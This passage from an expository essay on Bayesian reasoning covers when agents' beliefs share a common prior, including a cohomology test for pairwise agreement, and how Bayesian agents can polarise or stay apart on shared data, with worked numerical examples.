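If the agents had an ur-prior P, their three expected gains could not all be positive. When we multiply each agent's expected gain by the probability that P gives to the metals that agent still considers possible, the products add up to the expected total of all the payments under P, which is zero.

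Economists have a similar result for models that specify what each agent would believe after any data they might receive. Hellman (2013) explains in *Countable spaces and common priors* that, with finitely many possibilities, such beliefs have a common prior exactly when there is no bet that every agent expects to gain from, whatever data they receive, and whose payments always sum to zero. Hellman also gives an algorithm that constructs either the common prior or the bet.

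### When agreement in pairs is enough

Biesel and colleagues also give a version in which all three agents consider it possible that the metal is silver. The agents' probabilities change, but they again agree in pairs. Multiplying agent 1's probabilities by 16, agent 2's by 20 and agent 3's by 10 gives silver a weight of 4 for each agent.

| | Gold | Platinum | Aluminium | Bismuth | Silver | Iron | Copper |
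|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 | 6 | – |
| Agent 2 | – | – | – | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 | 4 | – | – |

The weights now match wherever two agents consider the same metal possible. Dividing the seven weights by their sum, 27, gives the ur-prior. This method works for any group whose members agree in pairs and all consider at least one possibility in common. If two agents agree on the odds of iron to silver and give silver the same weight, they must give iron the same weight. Biesel proved the general result and showed that the ur-prior is then unique.

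Agreement in pairs can guarantee an ur-prior even if no possibility is shared by all the agents. We can picture the overlaps with a dot for each agent, a line between any two agents who share a possibility, and a shaded triangle between any three who share one. Roughly, agreement in pairs guarantees an ur-prior if shaded triangles fill every loop of lines. If they leave a hole, some choice of probabilities with the same pattern of overlaps will agree in pairs but have no ur-prior. The three agents in the example form a shaded triangle with silver and an empty one without it.

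The exact condition comes from algebraic topology, the branch of mathematics that detects holes by algebra. Let A_i be the support of agent i's distribution P_i. For each line in the diagram, define

g(i, j) = log [P_i(A_i ∩ A_j) / P_j(A_i ∩ A_j)].

This compares the probabilities that the two agents give to their shared possibilities. If the agents have an ur-prior P, then P_i is P divided by P(A_i), and so

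g(i, j) = f(i) − f(j), where f(i) = −log P(A_i).

Conversely, suppose the agents agree in pairs and some numbers f(i) satisfy this equation on every line. If we divide each agent's probabilities by e^f(i), all the weights match, as they did for silver, and rescaling them gives an ur-prior. So agents who agree in pairs have an ur-prior exactly when we can put numbers on the dots such that g on each line is the difference between the numbers at its two ends.

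On a shaded triangle, agreement in pairs already guarantees part of this. If agents i, j and k all entertain y, then g(i, j) equals log [P_i(y)/P_j(y)], and the other two lines follow the same formula, so g(i, j) + g(j, k) = g(i, k). In topology, a cocycle is an assignment of numbers to lines that satisfies this equation on every shaded triangle. A coboundary is an assignment in which each line's number is the difference between the numbers on its two dots. Every coboundary is a cocycle, and the first cohomology is zero when every cocycle is also a coboundary.

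Biesel and colleagues proved that, for a given pattern of overlaps, agreement in pairs guarantees an ur-prior for every choice of probabilities if and only if the first cohomology of the diagram is zero.

For the three agents without silver, g is log 1.5 on each line going around the triangle, so the total is log 3.375. Differences between numbers on the dots always sum to zero around a loop, so g cannot be a coboundary. We can also find the hole by counting dimensions. We can choose three numbers freely on the three lines, but only two of the differences between dots are free, because adding a constant to every f(i) doesn't change the differences. The remaining dimension is the hole, and shading the triangle removes it by adding one equation.

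If the diagram has a hole, checking pairs might miss a conflict, but the agents can still have an ur-prior. Alice, Bob and Carol also form an empty triangle, but their odds are all even and multiply to 1, so they have an ur-prior. If their beliefs were (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0, 0.4), as in Biesel's smallest example, the odds would again multiply to 3.375 and they would have no ur-prior. If the agents form a chain in which each overlaps only with its neighbors, the diagram has no loops, so checking pairs is always enough.

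The theorem fails as stated because Biesel and colleagues let A_i include possibilities to which agent i gives zero probability. Suppose one agent considers a and b and gives them probabilities of 1 and 0, while another gives b and c 1/2 each. The condition for agreement in pairs does not apply, because the first agent gives the overlap zero probability. The diagram therefore has no lines and so no holes. But an ur-prior would have to give b zero probability to match the first agent and a positive probability to match the second, so none exists. Defining each A_i as exactly the agent's support corrects the theorem.

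### A fourth agent

Suppose the three agents who have no silver on their lists are joined by a fourth, who thinks the metal is platinum, iron or bismuth. The fourth agent shares a metal with each pair of the others, which adds three shaded triangles that together cover the hole. Counting confirms this, because the diagram's six lines and three equations leave three free numbers, the same number that differences between four dots allow.

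By the theorem, if every pair of agents now agreed, there would be an ur-prior. The original three have none, so the fourth agent must disagree with at least one of them. To agree with agents 1 and 2, the fourth must think iron 1.5 times as probable as platinum, and bismuth 1.5 times as probable as iron. The probabilities of platinum, iron and bismuth are then 4/19, 6/19 and 9/19. But agent 3 thinks platinum more probable than bismuth, so the fourth agent disagrees with agent 3.

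Someone judging a disagreement can expose a hidden conflict by asking agent 1 how probable bismuth seemed, compared with iron and platinum, before the metal turned out to be grey. Any answer that fits agent 1's present odds will conflict with agent 2 or agent 3. Agent 1 and that agent can then discuss a specific pair of metals.

### An ur-prior without a shared possibility

In another example, a fourth agent joins the three who consider silver possible and assigns probabilities of 2/11 to platinum, 3/11 to bismuth and 6/11 to iron. These match the weights of 2, 3 and 6 in the earlier table, so the same ur-prior works for all four agents. Any three of them have a metal they all consider possible, but no metal is possible for all four. The diagram therefore has four shaded triangles around a hollow space, like the surface of a triangular pyramid. The hollow affects only the second cohomology,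 which is irrelevant to ur-priors.

The support test shows whether everything the agents learned could be true at once, whereas an ur-prior shows that they could have started from one distribution and only ruled out possibilities, even if one of them ruled out the truth.

| Beliefs | Possible for every agent | Ur-prior |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (1/2, 1/2, 0) and Bob (0, 1/2, 1/2) | b | Yes |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Both hypotheses | No |
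| Alice, Bob and Carol, after each finds a different box empty | None | Yes |
| Three metal agents without silver | None | No |
| Four metal agents with silver | None | Yes |

Two agents can share an ur-prior even if they assign positive probability to entirely different boxes. If Alice holds (1/2, 1/2, 0) and Bob holds (0, 0, 1), both could have reached their beliefs by updating (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) on different data, although at least one of them must be mistaken about box c.

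An ur-prior is still useful after such a mistake. In the four-agent example, exactly one agent has ruled out each of silver, iron, bismuth and platinum, while three agents have ruled out each of the other metals. Suppose that the agents are equally likely to have wrongly ruled out the true metal, and that such mistakes are rare and independent. The four metals then keep their ur-prior weights of 4, 6, 3 and 2, so the probability that the metal is iron is about 40%.

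### Loops and rounded numbers

Economists found the loop test earlier, for models that include what each agent would believe after other data. *From posteriors to priors via cycles* (Rodrigues-Neto, 2009) showed that such beliefs have a common prior exactly when they satisfy an equation for every loop. *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) gives a version that also constructs the prior. It requires that each agent give positive probability to every state their data allow, and that any two states be connected by a series of steps, each between two states that some agent's data allow together. The construction gives one state a weight of 1 and follows these steps to the others, multiplying the weight each time by that agent's probability for the new state divided by their probability for the old one. If every route to a state gives the same weight, rescaling the weights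 to sum to 1 gives a common prior.

A common prior can be fragile. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a digit, 0 or 1, and each thinks the other's digit matches with probability 0.8. A prior with 0.4 on each matching pair and 0.1 on each mismatched pair explains these beliefs. If Alice instead puts the probability of a match at 0.81 when she sees a 0, the probability ratios around the loop of four states multiply to about 0.94 rather than the 1 that a common prior requires, so no common prior exists. In finite models of this kind, arbitrarily small changes in beliefs can destroy a common prior if there are loops, while every choice of beliefs has a common prior if there are none.

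Rounding alone can therefore make agents fail an exact loop test. If the metal agents rounded their probabilities to whole percentages, the unrounded value of each 1.5 ratio could be anywhere from about 1.44 to 1.56. The product would lie between about 3.0 and 3.8, so rounding could not explain the conflict. If they rounded to the nearest tenth, 0.3 and 0.2 could both stand for numbers very close to 0.25. The product could then be barely above 1, so rounding could explain almost all of the apparent conflict.

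Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a prior distance ε, between 0 and 1, for agents whose beliefs almost fit a common prior. It cannot be common knowledge among these agents that each expects to gain ε times the largest payment in a bet. Common knowledge means that all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. The distance shrinks as the agents acquire more information.

### The cost of checking

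The support test for n agents and m possibilities takes at most nm look-ups, or 2,000 for 20 agents and 100 possibilities. Checking whether each pair of agents agrees takes on the order of n²m steps. For example, 20 agents form 190 pairs, each with up to 100 possibilities to check. Computing the first cohomology takes polynomial time in the number of agents. Biesel and colleagues therefore have a fast method for any group whose diagram has no holes.

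They suggest that finding out whether an ur-prior exists is probably NP-hard in general, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. That cannot be the obstacle when the agents have listed all their probabilities, because the proof of their own theorem leads to a direct check:

1. Take one agent's probabilities as the weights of the possibilities that agent entertains.
2. Find an agent who entertains something that already has a weight, and rescale that agent's probabilities to match it.
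3. Compare the rescaled numbers with any other weights already assigned, and stop if they differ, because no ur-prior exists.
4. Add weights for the agent's remaining possibilities and go on to the next agent.

Agents with no connection to the rest can start again with their own scale. This procedure uses each stated probability once, so it takes about as much computation as the support test, and it needs no topology. The theorem is more useful when one knows which possibilities the agents entertain but not the probabilities they assign, or when the agents can only compare beliefs two at a time.

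In the economists' models, the number of loops can be large. Hellwig (2011), in *From Posteriors to Priors via Cycles*, found that checking loops of four steps or fewer is enough if any data one agent might receive can occur together with any data another might receive.

All these counts apply only when someone can list the possibilities. Fifty yes-or-no questions have about 10¹⁵ combinations of answers, and agents with beliefs about them usually state a few probabilities and leave the rest implicit. Biesel and colleagues suspect that the general problem is hard, which is much more plausible for beliefs of this kind.

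## When the same data leave two agents apart

Alice and Bob may see the same data, such as a test result or a series of coin tosses, and still disagree. If both update correctly, they must differ in their priors, their likelihoods or their ideas about what influences what. Shared data can even drive their beliefs further apart, although this cannot happen in some kinds of problem.

### One quantity and one signal

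Take a yes-or-no question first, and suppose that Alice and Bob have different priors but accept the same likelihoods. Each agent's belief changes by

P(yes | data) − P(yes) = P(yes) × P(no) × [P(data | yes) − P(data | no)] / P(data).

The factors outside the square brackets are positive for anyone who is not already certain, so the sign of the expression inside them determines the direction of the change. Alice and Bob agree on that expression, so the data move both agents towards "yes" or both towards "no".

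A similar result holds for a quantity with several ordered values. Suppose Bob expects higher values than Alice, meaning that for every threshold, he is at least as confident as she is that the quantity exceeds it. The two polarise if a shared signal raises Bob's confidence for some thresholds and lowers it for none, while it lowers Alice's for some and raises it for none. *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) proved that this cannot happen to Bayesian agents who agree on the likelihoods.

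Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, sketches the proof. Conditioning raises an agent's probability for a value exactly when the signal's likelihood at that value is above the agent's own average likelihood. If Alice and Bob polarise, Alice's probability for the lowest value cannot fall and Bob's cannot rise, so the likelihood there is at least Alice's average and at most Bob's. At the highest value the roles reverse, so the likelihood is at least Bob's average and at most Alice's. The two averages and the likelihoods at both ends are therefore all equal, and neither agent's probability changes at either end. Repeating the argument for the next values inward shows that none of their probabilities change.

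The agents' averages can still move apart. Suppose a river is 1, 2 or 3 metres deep. Alice's probabilities for these depths are (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and Bob's are (0.10, 0.45, 0.45). Both hear a report that is half as probable if the depth is 2 metres as it is if the depth is 1 or 3. Alice moves to about (0.58, 0.29, 0.13), and her average depth falls from 1.65 to 1.55 metres. Bob's rises from 2.35 to 2.45. But Alice has raised her probability for 3 metres, and Bob has raised his for 1 metre, so they have not polarised in the strict sense. The proof covers quantities with finitely many possible values, and Danenberg notes that the question is still open for continuous ones.

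### A second uncertain variable

The agents can move in opposite directions on a yes-or-no question if the data also depend on something else they disagree about, such as whether a source is trustworthy. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) gives the example of two managers, Alice and Bob, deciding whether to promote Carol. Her CV says that she appears in *The Directory of Notable People*. If the directory is reputable, a qualified candidate's CV lists it with probability 0.9 and an unqualified candidate's with probability 0.1. If it is disreputable, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, because unqualified people are more likely to pad a CV with it.

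Both managers accept these four numbers. Suppose Alice gives Carol a 0.6 chance of being qualified and the directory a 0.9 chance of being reputable, while Bob's figures are 0.4 and 0.1. Each initially treats the two questions as independent.

| Carol | Directory | Likelihood | Alice before | Alice after | Bob before | Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | Reputable | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.887 | 0.04 | 0.103 |
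| Unqualified | Reputable | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.066 | 0.06 | 0.017 |
| Qualified | Disreputable | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.011 | 0.36 | 0.103 |
| Unqualified | Disreputable | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.54 | 0.776 |

The two rows in which Carol is qualified sum to about 0.90 for Alice, up from 0.60, and about 0.21 for Bob, down from 0.40. Alice and Bob agree on how likely the entry is under each combination, but they average over the directory's reputation with different weights. For Alice, the entry has probability 0.82 if Carol is qualified and 0.14 if she is not. For Bob, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.46. Both come to trust the directory more, with Alice going from 0.90 to 0.95 and Bob from 0.10 to 0.12.

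Jern and colleagues use Bayesian networks to find out when this can happen. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, together with the probabilities of each variable given its causes. The agents agree on the arrows and these conditional probabilities, and differ only in their priors for the variables with no causes in the diagram. There are seven ways to connect a hypothesis, the data and one further variable V if the data influence nothing else.

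| Connections | Can the agents move in opposite directions? |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis influences both V and the data | No |
| V influences the hypothesis, which influences the data | No |
| The hypothesis influences V, which influences the data | No |
| As in the row above, but the hypothesis also influences the data directly | No |
| V and the hypothesis separately influence the data | Yes |
| V influences the hypothesis and the data, and the hypothesis influences the data | Yes |
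| V influences the hypothesis and the data, which have no direct link | Yes, if V has at least three values |

For a yes-or-no hypothesis, the agents must update in the same direction whenever their differences affect the data only through the hypothesis. They then agree on how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, so the argument about the square brackets applies. In the promotion example, they would disagree about how probable the data are even if they knew whether Carol was qualified, because they disagree about the directory. The sixth arrangement fits a detective and a newcomer who hear the same alibi. The newcomer takes it as a sign of innocence, but the detective already suspects the speaker and notices a detail that only the culprit would know.

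Psychologists have often treated divergence as irrational while expecting reasonable people to converge when the evidence is mixed. Jern and colleagues find no basis for treating the two differently. In the four arrangements where divergence is impossible, it is also impossible for the agents to converge with the more confident one becoming less confident and the other more so. Both are possible in the remaining three.

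Several simulations tested whether divergence needs carefully chosen numbers by drawing the probabilities at random, 20,000 times in each simulation. The agents moved in opposite directions in about 10% to 23% of the trials, excluding the arrangement where this is impossible because V has only two values. Half of these cases were divergence and half were convergence. The results suggest that divergence is not unusual, but the probabilities in real problems are not drawn at random, so the simulations cannot show how often people have a good reason to diverge.

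### Reinterpreting experiments on people

In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of it. One concluded that it deters crime and the other that it has no effect. Afterwards, supporters were more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against. Many psychologists took this as evidence of biased reasoning.

Jern and colleagues show how mixed evidence could have this effect on unbiased agents. Two Republicans, Rogers and Rudolph, and two Democrats, Davis and Daly, are running in an election. Alice gives them probabilities of winning of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, in that order, and Bob gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Each poll names the eventual winner with probability 0.7 and each of the other candidates with probability 0.1. One poll names Rogers and another names Daly.

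If the polls err independently, this pair of results has a likelihood of 0.07 if Rogers or Daly will win and 0.01 if Rudolph or Davis will. Alice's probability of a Republican victory rises from 0.80 to about 0.85, and Bob's falls from 0.20 to about 0.15. The polls favour neither party, but they leave Rogers and Daly as the main contenders. Alice's probability rises because she already thought Rogers six times as likely to win as Daly, but the Republicans as a whole only four times as likely to win as the Democrats.

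A second example was inspired by Daniel Batson's 1975 experiment on religious belief and disconfirming information. A believer expects followers of a divine Christ to suffer persecution, while a sceptic thinks a divine Christ would have protected them. Learning that Christians are persecuted can then strengthen both the believer's belief and the sceptic's disbelief.

These examples undermine the inference that people whose beliefs diverge must be irrational, but they do not show that the people in the experiments reasoned well. Jern and colleagues say they do not claim that their election model explains the death penalty study. To explain that study, one would need to know what the participants believed about the research they were given and its methods before they read it.

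A more reliable sign of irrationality is a change of belief that the agent could have predicted. A Bayesian agent's possible posteriors must average to the prior. If Carol's CV had not mentioned the directory, Alice would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.24 and Bob would have risen from 0.40 to 0.50. Alice expects the entry with probability 0.548, so her possible posteriors average to 0.548 × 0.898 + 0.452 × 0.239 = 0.60, which is her prior. Jern and colleagues contrast this with a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whatever the next spin produces, which no prior and likelihoods can justify.

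The objection in *polarization is not standard bayesian*, a LessWrong essay, is based on the same requirement. The essay accepts that standard models can explain many features of polarisation, but argues that people sort themselves ideologically in ways that make their later beliefs predictable. If someone who joins a political group can foresee which way their opinions will move over the next ten years, the examples above do not explain the change.

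An agent can sometimes predict, however, how another agent's belief will change. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* includes a theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen about agents who agree on likelihoods and learn about one ordered quantity. If higher signals favour higher values, and one agent's prior leans towards higher values in a suitably strong sense, each agent expects the other's average belief to move towards the prior average of the agent making the prediction. This can fail when a second variable matters. In the promotion example, Bob expects Alice to drop from 0.60 to about 0.47 on average, which is closer to his 0.40. But Alice expects Bob to drop from 0.40 to about 0.34, further from her 0.60, because she thinks the entry will probably appear and that he will misread it.

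### Moving apart on every question

Alice and Bob disagreed more about Carol after seeing her CV, but the second variable, the directory, seemed to serve only to produce that disagreement. Danenberg shows that two agents can polarise on every question at once. In one example, the two questions are which economic policy is best and which immigration policy is best, and each has a liberal and a conservative answer. Alice and Bob learn only that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative.

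| Economic and immigration policy | Alice before | Alice after | Bob before | Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal, conservative | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative, liberal | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

On each question, Alice's probability for the liberal answer rises from 5/8 to 3/4, while Bob's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The evidence rules out the mixed combinations, which had kept both probabilities closer to 1/2.

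Further evidence of the same kind will not resolve their disagreement. Danenberg proves that as independent signals from one source accumulate indefinitely, an agent's beliefs almost surely converge to the prior restricted to the possibilities that the signals cannot distinguish from the truth. If the signals cannot distinguish "both liberal" from "both conservative", Alice will keep her odds of 3 to 1 and Bob his of 1 to 3.

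Only some evidence can polarise agents permanently in this way. For two questions, Danenberg gives three conditions that the evidence must meet, setting aside borderline priors. First, the combinations of answers that the evidence leaves open must include the lowest and highest answer to each question, and so must the combinations it rules out. Second, the evidence must not clearly favour low or high answers overall. Third, it must not always pair high answers to one question with low answers to the other. When each question has two answers, only the evidence in the table meets all three conditions. Learning that the answers must differ, for example, could not make Alice more liberal on both questions, because her probabilities for the two liberal answers already sum to 5/4 and would have to sum to 1 afterwards.

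When the questions have more than two answers, evidence can polarise the agents without making the answers line up. For some priors, evidence that rules out only the two extreme combinations of answers does this.

Two agents can also move further apart when they learn that exactly one of two claims is true, if each agent favors a different claim. Suppose Alice and Bob learn that exactly one of the two medicines a patient took worked. Alice had given the first a 0.6 chance of working and the second 0.4, independently, and Bob had the reverse. Alice's probability that the first medicine worked rises from 0.6 to 0.69, and Bob's falls from 0.4 to 0.31. Data from more patients who take both medicines will not settle which one works. Loh and Phelan (2017) study the general problem, in which the data have fewer dimensions than the model behind them. They find that agents with different priors can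 disagree forever about identical data, and that their disagreement can grow as they see more.

There are limits to how thoroughly shared data can polarise two agents. Alice became more liberal on each question, but her probability that both answers are conservative rose from 1/8 to 1/4. This probability had to move in the same direction as Bob's, because the data left that combination possible for both of them. Danenberg uses such joint claims to define stronger kinds of polarisation.

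| The agents move apart on | After one signal | After unlimited signals |
|---|---|---|
| Each question taken separately | Possible | Possible |
| Also, whether several answers all exceed given thresholds | Possible | Impossible |
| Also, every claim that raising an answer can make true but never false | Impossible | Impossible |

"At least one of the answers is conservative" is a claim of the last kind. No signal can polarise agents on all such claims, and the proof extends the one for a single ordered quantity.

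Surveys usually ask about one issue at a time, so they measure the weakest kind of polarisation, which is the easiest to reconcile with Bayesian updating. This kind need not be common, though Danenberg gives an example in which both agents consider it probable beforehand. Danenberg also finds that larger polarisation has to be less probable.

### What merges in the long run

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two agents who watch the same endless sequence of observations will come to agree in their predictions for the rest of it, provided that their beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, meaning that neither rules out any event the other considers possible. Under this condition, both agents are certain that the total variation distance between their predictions (the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event) will shrink to zero.

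If the condition holds in only one direction, so that Bob rules out everything Alice rules out, Bob is still certain that their beliefs will merge, but Alice may not be.

The reason is that, under absolute continuity, Bob is certain that the ratio between his and Alice's probabilities for everything they have seen so far will settle at a positive, finite number. If the agents kept making very different predictions, new observations would keep the ratio from settling.

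Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6. Alice is 90% confident that it is 0.5 and Bob is 10% confident, so Alice puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.51 and Bob puts it at 0.59. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the data favour 0.5 over 0.6 by a factor of about 7.7, and the gap between their predictions has shrunk from 0.08 to about 0.05. After 400 tosses with 200 heads, the gap is about 0.0003. The two agents who were each certain of a different bias did not meet the condition, so their predictions never merged.

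In the coin example, Alice and Bob also come to agree about the bias. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it concerns only future observations. For hypotheses, we need an earlier theorem, which Joseph Doob proved in 1949. If no two hypotheses give the same distribution over the data, then an agent is certain to learn which one is true as the data accumulate, unless the true hypothesis belongs to a set to which the agent's prior gives probability zero. If two hypotheses make the same predictions, the agents' forecasts can merge completely while the agents still disagree about which hypothesis is true.

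Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that shared evidence, whether finite or infinite, does not guarantee that rational agents will agree, or even that they will not move further apart. The finite case is easy to illustrate if "further apart" means a larger distance between their beliefs. Suppose Alice's probabilities for the guilt of three suspects are (0.98, 0.018, 0.002) and Bob's are (0.98, 0.002, 0.018). The total variation distance between them is only 0.016. If both learn that the first suspect is innocent, Alice's probabilities become (0, 0.9, 0.1) and Bob's become (0, 0.1, 0.9), and the distance rises to 0.8. This happens even though their probabilities moved in the same direction for every suspect. They already disagreed about which of the other two was more likely to be guilty, but this had little effect on the distance while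 each gave those two a combined probability of only 0.02.

### Causal stories that observation cannot separate

People who use their phones late at night often sleep badly. Alice puts the odds at 9 to 1 that phone use causes poor sleep rather than the reverse, and Bob puts them at 1 to 9. Suppose these are the only two explanations, and the agents agree on the probabilities under each.

- If phone use is the cause, half of all people use their phones late, and poor sleep affects 80% of them and 20% of the others.
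- If poor sleep is the cause, half of all people sleep badly, and 80% of them and 20% of the others use their phones late.

Both explanations predict that 40% of people will have both habits, 40% neither, 10% only the first and 10% only the second. Any answer a new person gives in a survey is therefore equally probable under either explanation, so the odds never change. After a million responses, Alice's odds are still 9 to 1 and Bob's are still 1 to 9, although they assign the same probabilities to what the next person will report.

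We can always construct such a pair of explanations for two variables, because any joint distribution factors in both directions:

P(x) × P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y).

In practice, the agents would not know the percentages in advance, and each explanation would allow a range of them. The survey might then somewhat favour the explanation that made the observed percentages more probable. But if both explanations give the true percentages a positive density, the factor settles at a finite number as the survey grows.

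An intervention can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose researchers choose people at random and have them use their phones late. If phone use causes poor sleep, each person will sleep badly with probability 0.8. If it does not, the probability remains 0.5. Each bad night therefore multiplies the odds that phones are the cause by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each good night multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If 16 out of 20 people sleep badly, the combined factor is about 47. Bob's odds go from 9 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favour, and Alice's rise to about 425 to 1 in favour. If 32 out of 40 sleep badly, even Bob's odds rise to about 250 to 1 in favour.

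Sometimes an outside event can substitute for an experiment. If the phone network fails in one town, and this affects sleep only by stopping people from using their phones, Alice expects the town to sleep better and Bob expects no change. Data on a third variable, here the network failure, can therefore settle a disagreement that data on phone use and sleep alone could not.

However, an experiment can only distinguish hypotheses that predict different results. If the agents also consider that stress might cause both phone use and poor sleep, making people use their phones will not distinguish this from Bob's explanation, because poor sleep has a probability of 0.5 under both. To distinguish them, the researchers would need to change how well people sleep and see whether their phone use changes too.

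### Slight doubt about what the signals mean

Two causal explanations with identical predictions are an extreme case. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that agents who are almost sure how their evidence relates to the truth do not always end up almost in agreement.

In their simplest model, the truth is either A or B, and Alice and Bob see an endless series of public signals, each reading "a" or "b". In the standard version, everybody knows the probability that a signal matches the truth, such as 0.7. The share of "a" signals then settles at 0.7 if the truth is A and at 0.3 if it is B, so both agents learn the answer. Acemoglu and colleagues make each agent slightly unsure of the match rate. For each possible truth, the agent spreads some probability density over every long-run share r of "a" signals. Write f_A(r)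 for the density if the truth is A and f_B(r) for the density if it is B. In the limit,

odds of A to B = prior odds × f_A(r) / f_B(r).

An infinite amount of data is therefore only as informative as a single observation of r. If both densities are positive everywhere, no value of r can make the agent completely certain.

Suppose Alice is 99% sure that the match rate is within 0.005 of 0.70, and Bob is 99% sure that it is within 0.005 of 0.72. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. Alice starts with a probability of 1/3 for A and Bob with 2/3. If exactly 70% of the signals read "a", their probabilities for A change as follows.

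| Number of signals | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | more than 0.999 | about 0.92 |
| 20,000 | more than 0.999 | about 0.67 |

After 100 signals, neither agent can tell a rate of 0.70 from one of 0.72, and both are nearly certain of A. After 20,000, Bob can see that the share is neither 0.72 nor 0.28, as he expected it to be, and concludes that he misunderstood the signals. He had given that possibility a probability of 1%, and under it a share of 0.70 is equally probable whether the truth is A or B, so he returns to his prior on A and B. Both agents still expect 70% of future signals to read "a", so their predictions have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies.

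The agents can even foresee this. At the start, Alice is about 99% sure that she will learn the truth and that Bob will not, and Bob is equally sure of the reverse.

The main theorem generalises the example. However the standard version is set up, arbitrarily small doubts about the signals can leave the agents substantially apart after infinitely many signals, and both are almost sure beforehand that this will happen. This is true even if the match rates they expect become equal as the doubts vanish. A further theorem explains the middle of the table. If the agents would agree in the standard version, sufficiently small doubts keep them close together for any chosen number of signals before they separate.

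Bob's retreat may seem unreasonable, since 70% "a" signals seems good evidence for A even to someone who expected 72%. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reversal with the example of inspectors who find radioactive residue in a country suspected of having a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue in every building would suggest that the instruments were faulty. The example is persuasive for results far from what anybody expected, but less so for results that are only slightly off, like Bob's. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove a version of their result in which more "a" signals never count against A. The agents can still end up disagreeing substantially in that version, but they are no longer almost sure that they will.

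How much disagreement remains depends on how quickly the agents' densities fall away from the rates they expect. Acemoglu and colleagues consider smooth densities that become more and more concentrated. Agreement survives if the tails fall off exponentially, as a normal distribution's do, but fails if they fall off like a power of the distance and the agents expect different match rates. (One summary list in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round, but the derivation before it is clear.)

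For instance, suppose both agents give A a prior probability of 1/2, Alice expects a match rate of 0.6, Bob expects 0.8, and 60% of the signals read "a". Alice becomes almost certain of A. For Bob, the observed share is 0.2 away from what he expects under A and 0.4 away from what he expects under B. If his density falls with the inverse square of the distance, the density is four times as high under A, so his probability of A rises only to 0.8, however small his doubts about the match rate were. If his density has normal tails instead, the ratio grows without limit as his doubts shrink, so he too becomes almost certain of A.

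This also makes the result less worrying. The large disagreement in the table depends on densities that drop abruptly at the edge of a narrow range. If the power-law agents had expected 0.70 and 0.72, as in the earlier example, Bob would have ended up at about 0.998. With smooth densities like theirs, agents need noticeably different expectations about the signals to remain far apart. If they share exactly the same densities, small doubts don't keep them apart, because any share of signals that convinces one of them will convince the other.

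### Models with different variables

So far, Alice and Bob have used the same variables. Agents often use different ones, and each may regard the other's extra variables as irrelevant. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the records of the same 200 patients, half of whom received a treatment.

| Patients | Treated, recovered | Untreated, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
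| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Alice's model contains only treatment and recovery, and she concludes that the treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 14 percentage points. Bob's model also contains severity, which he thinks influenced who received the treatment, and he concludes that the treatment raises the chance by 10 points in both severity groups. More records of the same kind will make both more confident, because the percentages in the table will settle near their current values.

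The economists George Mailath and Larry Samuelson studied agents who each reason with a deliberately incomplete model. They found that such agents often still disagree after telling one another their beliefs, unless their models differ only trivially.

Whether Bob is right to include severity depends on when doctors recorded it. If they recorded it before treatment and gave the treatment mainly to the sickest patients, he is right to compare patients of equal severity. But if they recorded it a week later, the treatment may itself have made some cases severe, and his comparison would hide that harm. The table is the same in both situations, so the agents have to find out when doctors recorded severity, or run a randomized trial. For a similar mix of patients, Alice expects such a trial to show recovery rates of 58% with the treatment and 72% without it, while Bob expects 70% and 60%.

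## Bringing the agents to agreement

Two agents who start from the same prior and differ only in their data can reach agreement by sharing the data, combining their posteriors with a formula, or repeatedly telling each other their probabilities until these stop changing. Sharing the data is the most reliable method, but agents often cannot do it, and the other two can leave them agreeing on a worse answer than their combined data would support.

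### Sharing the data

Suppose Alice has learned x₁ and Bob has learned x₂. If each tells the other what they learned, that single exchange is enough for both to condition the common prior on the same data and arrive at P(Y | x₁, x₂). When Alice says that c was empty and Bob says that a was empty, both become certain of b.

The agents also have to say how they got their data. In the Monty Hall game, "c is empty" supports different conclusions depending on whether somebody looked behind c or watched the host open it. The agents must also recognise any data they have in common, because two doctors who each mention a worrying scan have one piece of evidence, not two, if they mean the same scan.

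In practice, an agent may be able to share only a probability, not the data behind it. An experienced doctor cannot pass on everything learned from twenty years of patients, a company may have promised to keep its records private, and most people remember their conclusions longer than their reasons.

### Multiplying the posteriors

Let Q₁ and Q₂ be Alice's and Bob's posteriors, and P their common prior. If their data are conditionally independent given the answer y, then

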